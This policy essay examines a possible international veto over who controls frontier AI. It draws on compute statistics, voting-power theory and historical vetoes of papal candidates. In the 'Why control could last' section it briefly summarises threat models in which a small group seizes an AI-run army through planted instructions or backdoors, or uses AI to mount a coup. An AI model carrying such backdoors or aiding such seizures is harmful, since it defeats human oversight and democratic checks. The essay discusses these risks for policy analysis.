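# International veto rights over who may control frontier AI

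## Who controls frontier AI now, and what a veto would change

An international veto right over frontier AI would let a group of states jointly stop a particular company or government from taking control of the most capable AI systems, but would not let them choose who controls those systems instead. No treaty creates such a right, though states have held comparable rights over who becomes pope or UN Secretary-General.

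Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the means of building them. Frontier developers are the organisations that train these systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts an organisation as a frontier developer if it has more computing power than nearly anyone else, or if it competes globally on capability with less (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Epoch AI gives the leading Chinese laboratories as an example of the second kind.

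### Weights and compute

Training is a long computation that adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well. The weights fit in computer files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

Most leading developers therefore keep their weights private and sell access over a network. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released within ten days, none of them available to download. Holding the weights also lets a developer decide who gets which version. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its general product, Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Both cost the same, but Anthropic restricts Mythos mainly to organisations that have passed its verification programmes. Some developers publish their weights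 instead, and because nobody can recall the copies, a veto over who controls such a model would come too late.

The other ingredient is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Since chips differ in power, Epoch AI measures them in equivalents of one widely used chip, the Nvidia H100. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Such figures date quickly, because new global computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

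### Why control could last

A lead in AI may be temporary, as companies' leads often are, but it could also last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a country or company at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing previously unexploited sources of power. It also describes how a small group might take over an army run by AI systems, using instructions planted by insiders or backdoors.

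*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of competing views, includes the possibility that whoever first built an AI far beyond human ability could use that advantage to shut down every other AI programme by force, leaving no rival to catch up.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) focuses on companies. A developer that keeps its best systems for internal use could acquire state-level intelligence analysis and cyberweapons without the democratic checks that state agencies face. Advanced AI might also let a few people carry out a coup, which traditionally needs many conspirators, any of whom can refuse. The paper also describes an unplanned seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's systems for critical operations.

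These arguments concern systems more capable than today's, and they depend on whether a lead would compound faster than others could copy, regulate or resist it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the sceptical case that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Spreading powerful systems widely is not necessarily a remedy, because it creates monitoring problems of its own.

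The timing of a veto matters most. An early veto would rest on forecasts, while one used after a lead had become permanent would have no effect.

### The candidates

For the purposes of a veto, a candidate is any developer, state or other group that controls frontier AI, seeks control of it or is about to gain it. There are few candidates at the end of 2026.

| Developer | State with legal power over it | Compute used, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
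|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | United States | 1.19 million | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 0.62 million | SpaceX |
| Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek | China | no comparable estimate | not broken down |

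In Epoch AI's compute estimates, the order at the top is uncertain because the plausible ranges overlap, at 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 1.01 to 2.55 million for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI division.

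The leading developers are close in capability. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic tie at about 174 on Epoch AI's index of model capability. The Arena ranking is based on blind votes by users who compare models. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the last week of November, Google held the first three places in the overall ranking, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the next six. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd, with 1488 points against the leader's 1527. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth in the separate ranking for building web interfaces. Because these votes reflect what users like, they are poor evidence about the capabilities that would worry a foreign government, such as skill at cyberattack.

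The gap in compute is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, gives 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union.

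The United States is far ahead of China in AI compute. The largest unknown is how much compute has been smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, with a median equal to about a third of all Chinese compute. China's domestic production seems unlikely to close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

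Still, Moonshot and Alibaba make competitive models in a country with about a tenth of the compute, so a small share does not rule a developer out as a candidate. The list includes no developer from outside the United States and China. For now, a veto held by the rest of the world would apply almost entirely to organisations that answer to the US or Chinese government.

### Three layers of control

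Control means the practical ability to decide how a frontier system is trained, used, copied or shut down, regardless of who legally owns it. With a private developer, that ability is shared among the people who direct the company, the people who own it, and the government with legal power over it. Anthropic is a useful example because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to describe these arrangements to investors.

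A board of seven directs Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints four of the directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trust does not run the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly; it can only replace directors, who might then do so.

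Owning shares gives much less control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All the ordinary shares together carry 49.9%, so an investor who bought every share on the market could still be outvoted.

Even this arrangement could change without a sale. All seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over a safety decision, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. Practical control of the company would then shift, even though its name, its model weights and the servers holding them stayed the same.

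The government stands above both layers. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* says that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. Anthropic has since released successors to each. If the account is right, neither the trust's four directors nor the founders' 50.1% could stop the order from taking effect.

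However, a government with that kind of legal power can order a system switched off more easily than it can steer how the developer builds the next one. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, finds that private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI outside China's state-directed laboratories. Governments mostly lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate the models themselves.

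A veto of Anthropic could be an objection to its founders, to a future buyer, or to the United States government as the power behind the company. Each objection would call for a different remedy.

### What a veto right would and would not do

Suppose that five states hold a veto right, and developer X is about to gain control of the most capable AI system yet built. If the five vote to refuse X, it may not take control, or must give it up if it already has it. The five cannot hand X's systems to a rival, developer Y, or order X to sell to Y, even if Y wants to run them. What happens next depends on the default, the rule that applies when the states have refused every candidate or reached no decision. An earlier holder might keep control, or the system might stay switched off.

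Blocking and choosing are less distinct than they appear in the example. When there are few candidates, a group with the power to refuse them can in effect choose the winner by refusing all the others.

Several better-known ideas resemble this right. One is a safety licence, which depends on the system rather than on who controls it. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's argument that middle powers (states other than the United States and China with some weight in AI, such as India, Japan or Brazil) should open their combined markets only to developers that accept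 testing and audits. Under either scheme, X gets its approval if its system passes. The five states with a veto could still refuse X, because they object to X having the system at all, however well it behaves. But a veto does nothing about a badly built system whose controller is acceptable to those states, or about a system that escapes everybody's control. Anthropic raised the second danger with investors in its prospectus, which, NPR reports, offered no assurance that the company's safeguards would prove adequate.

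A moratorium, such as the treaty that the Persuasion essay calls for, would prohibit any company or country from developing superintelligent AI, so X and Y would both have to halt. A veto against X would let Y continue. People who think the technology is too dangerous in any hands would see this as a fatal defect in the veto, but it may appeal to people who fear domination by one company or government.

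Miailhe describes a joint project that some call a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many states fund together. Middle powers would pool their research institutions, computing budgets and expertise, split the cost of training, and build their own systems. If the five states did this, they would have a frontier system and would together become a candidate to control frontier AI. A veto would cost far less but would not give them a system.

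International law contains no veto right over who may control frontier AI. Silja Vöneky, a professor of law in Freiburg, points out in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that high-risk AI, unlike other high-risk technologies, has no international treaty of its own. She thinks lawyers could draft one without much trouble but that the political will is missing. A narrower case supports her view. Goldberg reports in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the effort to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons recently suffered a setback. There also appears to be no published proposal for exactly this kind of veto. The closest proposals concern licences, bans and shared laboratories.

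Most states will never train a frontier model, so they might want a veto over who controls one. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that countries across Africa and the wider Global South mostly consume such models, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the risks from fraud, cyberattacks and lost work. With their present share of compute, these countries cannot build rival models, and they have no vote in the companies or governments that decide. A veto would give them a say in the one decision that could prove irreversible. It also requires less agreement than the alternatives, because governments that could never agree on who should control the most powerful AI might still agree to reject a particular candidate.

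## Why a right to block can turn into a power to appoint

A veto right can let states choose the winner by refusing all the other candidates. Whether it does depends mostly on how many refusals they can make relative to the number of candidates. It also depends on the default, because a state that likes the default can get it by refusing everyone else.

### Approving or refusing one candidate

Suppose five states vote on whether a candidate may take control. Each votes yes or no, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible groups of yes-voters, including the empty one. A winning coalition is a group large enough to approve the candidate by itself. A blocking coalition is a group large enough to prevent approval by voting no. If approval takes all five votes, only one of the 32 groups can approve, and each state can block alone. If approval takes three votes, 16 groups can approve, and blocking takes three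 states.

The sociologist James Coleman turned such counts into measures of power. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separated a member's power to prevent a decision from its power to initiate one, and both from the power of the whole body to act. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting*, sets out the formulas. Let n be the number of voters, W the number of winning coalitions, and S the number of winning coalitions that would lose without a particular state's vote. Then:

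- the group's power to act is W / 2ⁿ
- the state's power to prevent is S / W
- the state's power to initiate is S / (2ⁿ − W)

The power to prevent is the share of approvals that the state could have stopped by voting no. The power to initiate is the share of failed votes that it could have rescued by voting yes. For five states with one vote each, the formulas give these results:

| Votes needed to approve | Groups that can approve | States needed to block | Each state's power to prevent | Each state's power to initiate |
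|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16 of 32 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 of 5 | 6 of 32 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 32 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Under simple majority, a state has as much power to block a candidate as to get one approved. As the voting threshold rises, the power to block grows relative to the power to approve, until under unanimity each state can block any candidate but has almost no power to get one approved. So when there is only one candidate, blocking is different from appointing.

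Special decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) need 85% of the votes, and the United States has enough votes to block them alone. Leech calculates that this threshold gives the United States total power to prevent decisions but almost no power to initiate them. The next largest members have almost no power to do either. In 1943, the United States expected to hold 33% of the votes and wanted major decisions to require four-fifths. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, objected that the rule would obstruct changes the Americans wanted as much as it protected them from changes they disliked. The Americans insisted on it because they did not trust the new institutions.

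Coleman found that the UN Security Council's rules had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it made matters worse. The original Council had eleven members and could act only with seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions (2.8%) could win. The enlarged Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes, again including the permanent five, so 848 of 32,768 coalitions (2.6%) can win. These percentages are based on every coalition being equally likely, which is not true of real governments. Coleman used them to describe the rules and warned that they could not predict behaviour by themselves.

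The effect of a voting rule also depends on whether the states vote to approve a candidate or to refuse it. The five states above vote to approve, so silence counts against the candidate. If they vote to refuse instead, the candidate may go ahead unless they do so. When any one state can refuse, the numbers match Leech's example of a fire alarm, which any member of a group can set off and hardly anyone can prevent. When refusal takes all five states, any one of them can save the candidate by declining to join. A treaty under which the five "decide unanimously" could therefore let each state either stop a candidate or protect one, depending on which kind of vote it means.

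States can combine majority voting with a right of veto instead of choosing between pure majority and pure unanimity rules. Bouton and Llorente-Saguer (2014), with Malherbe, analyse a group whose members have private information and want to change the status quo only if the change leaves none of them worse off. They find that the combination keeps the main advantages of both rules, pooling what members know while protecting minorities. That would suit governments that hold secret intelligence about a candidate, provided they use the veto only for serious objections.

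### Appointment by elimination

Coleman's measures deal with one proposal at a time, but when m candidates compete for control and only one can have it, m − 1 refusals leave one winner. A state that holds all m − 1 refusals therefore appoints the controller. If several states share them, the last state to refuse chooses between the final two candidates.

Economists have designed voting systems that choose an outcome entirely by veto. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes one called "voting by veto", which Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978. Each voter proposes one option, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking off the option they like least. With n voters there are n + 1 options, so exactly one remains. Mueller wanted to protect individuals from unfair treatment, and the method guarantees that nobody gets their worst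 option.

A veto has no effect if it falls on a candidate someone else has already vetoed. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) includes the case of two voters with one veto each and three candidates. Of the nine ways they can cast their vetoes, six leave a single winner. In the other three, both voters veto the same candidate and two candidates remain. States that consult beforehand would rarely duplicate a veto, so consultation moves them from blocking candidates towards appointing one.

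An example with three states and four developers, J, K, L and M, shows how much influence one refusal can have. The rankings come from an example in *Sequential Elimination Voting Games* (Pavloff, Cazenave and Lang, 2022), with states in place of voters. From best to worst, North ranks the developers J, K, L, M. East ranks them L, K, J, M, and West ranks them L, J, M, K. Each state can refuse one developer, and they act in the order North, East, West.

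If each state refuses the remaining developer it likes least, North refuses M, East refuses J and West refuses K. L wins, which seems reasonable because East and West both like it best.

North can do better by refusing L first. That leaves J, K and M. East knows that West will refuse K if it gets the chance, so East is choosing between J and M. It prefers J, so it refuses M, West refuses K, and J wins. With one refusal, North has secured its own favourite over L, the first choice of both East and West. West still chose between the final two, as the last state always does, but North had already removed L.

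Pavloff and colleagues prove a general rule for such games. If all voters know each other's rankings and look ahead, the result is the same as if they had taken their turns in reverse order and each refused its least favourite remaining candidate. The last voter will always remove its least favourite candidate if that candidate reaches the final two, so nobody else needs to use a refusal on it. The same reasoning applies to the second-last voter, and so on back to the first. A voter with q turns never ends up with any of its q least preferred candidates.

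Looking ahead does only modest damage in the example. If a developer gets one point for every rival that each state ranks below it, L scores 7 and J scores 6. The same authors show that, with three voters, four candidates and one refusal each, the highest-scoring candidate can have up to twice the winner's score. Their result assumes that each voter knows the others' full rankings. Governments seldom know that much about each other, so a real state in North's position would take a risk by refusing L.

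A cap on refusals prevents states from eliminating all but one developer. Suppose each state still has one refusal, but a developer drops out only if two states refuse it. Three refusals can then remove at most one developer, so at least three of the four remain. If each state refuses its least favourite, North and East remove M, leaving J, K and L. Allowing only two effective refusals in total would also work, since at least two developers would remain. The Catholic monarchs who claimed a veto in papal elections had a similar limit of one name each.

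Requiring a majority for every refusal limits who can refuse, but only the cap on the number of refusals determines whether a majority can use them to choose a developer. If any two of the three states can refuse developers as often as they like, East and West can refuse J, K and M in turn and leave L as the only candidate, which has the same effect as voting to appoint it.

A treaty that gives out too many vetoes could rule out every candidate. The economist Hervé Moulin worked out the limit in 1981, and Ianovski and Kondratev explain his answer. When n voters face m candidates, the number of candidates that a group of k voters may veto is mk/n, rounded up to a whole number, minus one. Moulin proved that this formula always leaves at least one candidate, and that no rule which treats voters alike can exclude more candidates and still guarantee a survivor.

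For three states and four candidates, the formula gives one state one veto, two states together two, and all three together three, so the field can still shrink to a single candidate. With more voters, more candidates can survive. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev with five candidates and four voters, only one candidate survives. When a fifth voter joins, four survive, because no voter can block a candidate alone when there are as many voters as candidates. If fifteen states applied the formula to the eight developers taken from Epoch AI's list, no state could refuse a developer by itself. Two states together could refuse one, a majority of eight could refuse four, and all fifteen could refuse seven and so appoint the eighth, but few people would object to an appointment that fifteen governments agreed on.

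A minority that uses its veto to get the outcome it wants is not always abusing it. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine 100 people, of whom 60 prefer a to b and b to c, while 40 prefer b to c and c to a. A majority vote elects a. Under Moulin's formula, the 40 can veto a and the 60 can veto c, so b wins, and the minority gets its first choice just by blocking a. Whether that is fair depends on what the vote is for. It is hard to defend in a presidential election, since 60% of the public would oppose the winner. It makes sense for settling an armed conflict, because an outcome that 40% find intolerable will not end the fighting. Control of frontier AI resembles both cases, but it seems closer to a peace settlement if a lead could become permanent.

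The theory assumes that one candidate wins and that the list of candidates is fixed. But several developers share the frontier today, and vetoing one would leave the others competing much as before. New candidates can also appear, although the cost of compute keeps their number small. For both reasons, appointing a candidate by vetoing the others is harder than it is in the model.

The concentration of the industry makes it easier to turn a veto into a power to appoint. All the leading developers answer to either the American or the Chinese government. If a state could refuse every developer under one of those governments at once, a single refusal would leave control with the other. A cap on refusals would not prevent this if it counted that as one refusal, so any cap has to count the candidates that a refusal removes.

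### More veto holders, fewer survivors

States with veto rights can end up choosing who controls frontier AI without planning to. A veto agreement needs members, and the obvious way to attract a state is to offer it a veto of its own. Each additional veto holder can rule out more candidates, and if only one remains, blocking the others has the same effect as appointing it.

Suppose that each of n states refuses a given candidate with probability q, independently of the others. The candidate needs all of them to let it through, so it survives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With m candidates, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)ᵐ. For q = 0.2 and six candidates, the results are:

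| | 5 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|
| A particular candidate survives | 33% | 3.5% |
| At least one of six survives | 91% | 19% |
| Exactly one of six survives | 27% | 18% |

With fifteen states, the vetoes usually eliminate every candidate and the default takes over. When any candidate survives, only one does about nine times out of ten. The states have then appointed a controller by accident, and it may be a developer that most of them find merely tolerable.

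The 20% is only an illustration, but adding states has a strong effect at any plausible value. For a candidate to have the same 33% chance with fifteen states as with five, each state could refuse only about 7% of candidates. Raising the number of states needed to refuse a candidate makes much more difference. If eight of the fifteen must refuse, and each still objects 20% of the time, a candidate has a more than 99% chance of surviving. The veto would then rarely block anyone unless the states shared an objection.

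States would often share a reason to refuse, so the assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Allies read the same intelligence and worry about the same rivals. If the fifteen states formed three blocs of five, and the members of each bloc always refused together, a candidate would face only three independent chances of refusal. Its chance of surviving would be 0.8³, or 51%, instead of 3.5%, and at least one of the six candidates would survive almost 99% of the time.

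In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis uses geometry to explain why some extra vetoes matter and others do not. He defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a policy decision. Each possible policy is a point on a map, and each veto player has a favourite point. A veto player accepts any policy closer to that point than the status quo is, so the acceptable policies form a circle around it. A policy can replace the status quo only if it lies inside every player's circle. As the number of veto players grows, or as their favourite points move apart, the area where all the circles overlap shrinks and may eventually vanish.

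*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) shows that adding a veto player whose position lies between those of two existing ones does not change which proposals can pass. If states are placed on a line by how much they trust American developers, then under Tsebelis's assumptions any change from the status quo that the states at both ends accept is also acceptable to every state in between. A treaty could therefore give vetoes to ten additional moderate states without ruling out any candidate, whereas one new member with more extreme views than the rest could rule out several.

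The European Union offers some evidence that removing individual vetoes matters. In 1987 the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting where unanimity had been the norm. According to Tsebelis, this change led to hundreds of pieces of legislation and allowed the governments to complete the single market within five years. But the governments that gave up their vetoes presumably also wanted a single market, so the voting rule probably deserves only part of the credit.

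States can also have vetoes that don't appear in the formal rules. Suppose five states decide by majority, but the same three always make up the majority. Each of the three then has a veto in practice, because the coalition fails without it, and the other two have no influence.

Besides sharing objections with other states, a state may object to several candidates for the same reason, which makes it more likely that every candidate is vetoed. A state that distrusts the American government, for example, has a reason to refuse every American developer. If each state accepts or refuses all the American candidates together, and does the same with the Chinese ones, the six candidates are in effect two. The chance that at least one candidate avoids every veto is then 55% with five states and 7% with fifteen, compared with 91% and 19% if each state judged the six candidates independently.

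In the worst case, one veto holder always refuses American developers and another always refuses Chinese ones, so nobody on the present list can be approved. Giving vetoes to both the United States and China could easily produce this deadlock, and every decision would then depend on what happens by default when nobody is approved.

### Who gains from the default

Tsebelis uses the term "status quo" for convenience but notes that "default solution" would be more accurate, because a failure to decide does not always leave things as they were. When a veto blocks a decision about who may control frontier AI, the default can therefore determine who ends up in control.

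Suppose that two states, A and B, must both agree before anyone new takes control. They value the possible controllers as follows:

| Who has control | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent | 10 | 2 |
| Developer X | 6 | 6 |
| Developer Y | 4 | 9 |

If the incumbent stays whenever the states fail to agree, A in effect appoints the incumbent by blocking both challengers, since it values the incumbent at 10 and the challengers at 6 and 4. B also has a veto, but it doesn't help B, who would gladly accept X or Y and can't block the incumbent, who needs nobody's approval.

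If the default changes so that the system shuts down unless both states approve a controller, and a shutdown is worth 1 to each state, then both A and B will accept X or Y. But B will now accept the incumbent too, because 2 is still better than 1. The outcome therefore depends on who makes the proposal. If A can propose the incumbent and refuse to discuss anyone else, B will accept and get 2. If B can do the same with Y, A will accept and get 4.

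*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) studies this kind of power in local government. It considers an official who wants the largest possible budget and makes a proposal that voters can only accept or reject. The worse the consequences of rejection, the more the official can ask for. If an old bridge is in poor condition, voters will approve a more expensive replacement than they would if it were sound, even if they would all prefer a cheaper one.

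In their model, a large majority of voters can be better off if the official may raise some tax without asking them. When every dollar needs their approval, rejection means no service at all, and the official can use that threat to get an extravagant budget approved. A treaty that let states shut down a frontier system by withholding approval could weaken them in the same way. The more they depended on the system, the worse the terms they would accept to keep it running.

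Romer and Rosenthal saw a possible test in Oregon, where school districts needed a vote to spend more than a legal limit based on their 1916 budgets. In many districts the limit was zero, so rejecting the budget meant having no money for schools. They predicted that those districts would spend more than similar ones with a generous limit. They had not yet tested this when they published it, and a school budget is far simpler to vote on than control of a technology.

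A default between the two extremes can determine who gets control. Suppose that if A and B disagree, an older system stays in service under joint supervision, which is worth 5 to each. A then refuses Y, B refuses the incumbent, and X is the only controller both accept. Whoever wrote the default has therefore chosen X, even though neither state has the power to appoint a controller.

If such a treaty existed today, the United States would probably be in A's position. Most leading developers are American, so the American government would have little reason to approve a foreign challenger while the incumbents kept control by default. The other states would want a default that the United States disliked, but that would give the United States a reason to reject the treaty. A shutdown default would also need a way to enforce it, such as chips that stop working without a fresh approval, and each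 government would have to believe that the others would let the shutdown happen.

When the incumbent stays by default, B can also pay A for its consent. If the values in the table are sums of money, A loses 6 and B gains 7 when Y replaces the incumbent, so any payment between 6 and 7 leaves both better off. A can therefore sell its right to refuse, perhaps in exchange for a trade concession or access to the new system.

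States without a veto have nothing comparable to trade. *Voting and vetoing* models bargaining in a committee where only some members have a veto, and finds that the other members get none of the gains from the committee's decisions. Most countries outside a small veto group would be in that position, although real governments have other ways to exert pressure. The paper also examines adding more members without a veto and setting a deadline for negotiations as ways to curb the veto members' power. In a treaty on frontier AI, the default would take effect if the deadline passed without agreement, so a deadline would help the states that found the default easiest to accept.

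## How states have vetoed popes and UN Secretaries-General

From the seventeenth century until 1903, the rulers of France, Spain and Austria each claimed the right to exclude one candidate whenever the cardinals met to elect a pope. Today five states can each block any number of candidates for UN Secretary-General. Both vetoes are useful precedents for a veto over who controls frontier AI because they leave the final choice to another body, the cardinals for the pope and the UN General Assembly for the Secretary-General.

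### One name for each crown

A candidate for pope needs two-thirds of the votes, so any group of more than a third of the cardinals can stop him. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, rulers built such groups, using ambassadors and loyal cardinals to direct Spanish, German or French factions that kept promising candidates below two-thirds (Jamin, 2017, *Civile veto sive exclusivam omnino reprobamus*).

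A sovereign exercised the right of exclusion, or *jus exclusivae*, through a single cardinal, who announced that his sovereign objected to a particular colleague. The sovereign expected the other cardinals to elect someone else. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Right of Exclusion* traces the claim to Spain in 1605. O'Callaghan, in *Papal Elections, Veto Power in*, finds a clear formal claim by all three crowns only in the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

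*Prawo ekskluzywy jako sposób politycznego wpływu na wybór głowy Kościoła katolickiego* (Pieniężny, 2025) lists twelve successful vetoes between 1644 and 1903. Spain made five, France four and the Habsburg emperors three. They occurred in eleven of the period's 22 conclaves (the closed meetings that elect popes). But Pieniężny counts a veto as successful whenever the excluded cardinal lost, even if no one objected officially, so some of these cardinals might have lost anyway.

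Rulers could not send an ambassador into a conclave once it had begun, so each relied on a cardinal inside, usually one promoted at his government's request. According to O'Callaghan, this cardinal could choose to declare the exclusion formally or seek the same result through private hints and warnings.

By custom each crown could exclude only one candidate per conclave, so its cardinal wanted to wait until an unwelcome candidate was close to the two-thirds majority needed for election. If he spoke too early, he might waste the veto on someone who would have lost anyway, but he had to speak before the cardinals elected the man, because a veto had no effect afterward.

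France and Austria each delivered a veto too late at least once. In 1644 Spain vetoed Giulio Sacchetti, whom the French faction supported, and the cardinals elected Giovanni Battista Pamphilj. A week later, news reached Rome that Cardinal Mazarin was vetoing Pamphilj on behalf of the French king. In 1846 the cardinal carrying Austria's veto arrived after the election of Pius IX. States with only a few vetoes to use against AI developers would have the same reason to wait, but they would have no ballot count from which to judge how close a developer was to taking control.

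An exclusion also lasted only one conclave. Louis XIV of France blocked Benedetto Odescalchi in 1669–70, but the cardinals elected him at the next conclave, in 1676, as Innocent XI.

The Church never granted any government this right. Pius IV told the cardinals in 1562 to ignore interference by secular rulers, Clement XII repeated the instruction in 1732, and Pius IX forbade such interference in 1871. Yet the cardinals rarely elected a man one of the three crowns had formally excluded.

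The cardinals had practical reasons to comply with a veto. Until 1870 the pope also governed a large territory in Italy, so other rulers cared about his politics and could make trouble if they disliked them. Jamin quotes a Vatican study from 1903 which concluded that the cardinals had deferred to the crowns as the lesser evil. Cantwell (2003), in *Veni, Vidi, Veto!*, adds that tensions between popes and princes had caused more than thirty schisms, and that the veto might help to avoid more. The limit of one name probably helped too, since the cardinals still had plenty of other candidates.

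### The conclave of 1903

When Leo XIII died in July 1903, the favourite to succeed him was Mariano Rampolla, who had run the Vatican's diplomacy as Secretary of State for sixteen years. Rampolla had pursued good relations with France and Russia, and Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary thought this harmed his empire. Pieniężny also repeats the story that the emperor bore Rampolla a grudge for refusing a Catholic burial to the emperor's son, who had killed himself. Cantwell rejects this story, citing archival records that show Rampolla raised no objection to the burial and the emperor wrote to thank him.

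The emperor entrusted his veto to Jan Puzyna, the bishop of Kraków, a Polish city under Austrian rule. Puzyna had his own quarrel with Rampolla. He saw Russia as the main oppressor of the Poles, and Rampolla's friendliness towards it infuriated him. Puzyna later claimed the initiative for himself: "I used Austria; Austria did not use me."

Sixty-two cardinals took part, so the winner needed 42 votes. The following figures come from Cantwell, *1903 conclave* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and a press account of the time, Papers Past's *Interesting Conclave Facts*. None of these sources gives Giuseppe Sarto's total on the fourth ballot.

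| Ballot | Date | Rampolla | Sarto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 August, morning | 24 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 August, afternoon | 29 | 10 |
| 3 (veto announced) | 2 August, morning | 29 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 August, afternoon | 30 | – |
| 5 | 3 August, morning | 24 | 27 |
| 6 | 3 August, afternoon | 16 | 35 |
| 7 | 4 August | 10 | 50 |

After the second ballot, Georg Kopp, the leading German cardinal, tried to make the veto unnecessary by offering to let Rampolla nominate a candidate of his choice if he withdrew. Rampolla refused because withdrawing would have meant accepting the veto. If he had agreed, Austria's threat to exclude him from the papacy would have given him a say in who became pope.

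Puzyna asked the conclave's officials to make the announcement for him, but both the secretary and the dean, Luigi Oreglia, refused, so he read it out himself. Oreglia replied that the conclave could not accept the message officially or unofficially and would take no account of it. Rampolla protested against what he called a serious attack on the Church's freedom.

Historians and witnesses have disagreed about whether the veto decided the election. Pieniężny concludes that it prevented Rampolla from becoming pope, and Suchánek writes in *Mariano Rampolla del Tindaro* that Rampolla lost the cardinals' support after the veto. But the French cardinal François-Désiré Mathieu, who was at the conclave, wrote that the veto had no effect on the result, and the secretary of the conclave, Rafael Merry del Val, was certain that Rampolla would never have won.

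Merry del Val is a poor witness. According to CSUN's *Sede Vacante 1903*, he organised opposition to Rampolla and support for Sarto during the conclave, which went far beyond his duties as secretary. That November, Sarto, by then Pius X, made him a cardinal and gave him Rampolla's old job. Mathieu's opinion carries more weight because he had supported Rampolla, although, as a French cardinal, he would hardly have wanted to credit Austria with choosing the pope.

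The voting figures mostly support Mathieu. On the second ballot, before the announcement, 33 cardinals voted for someone other than Rampolla, and 21 were enough to block him. He needed 13 more votes and had just gained five. Some of the German cardinals had also decided that Girolamo Gotti, who was in second place, had limited appeal, and were moving to Sarto as the best alternative. Immediately after the veto, Rampolla gained one vote, which the account in Papers Past took as a show of defiance by the cardinals.

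Sarto made his biggest early gain, from 10 votes to 21, on the third ballot. Accounts differ on when Puzyna announced the veto. Cantwell writes that he spoke as that ballot began, but in the wiki's account he spoke as the cardinals were completing it. If the wiki's account is right, the announcement can't explain most of those votes.

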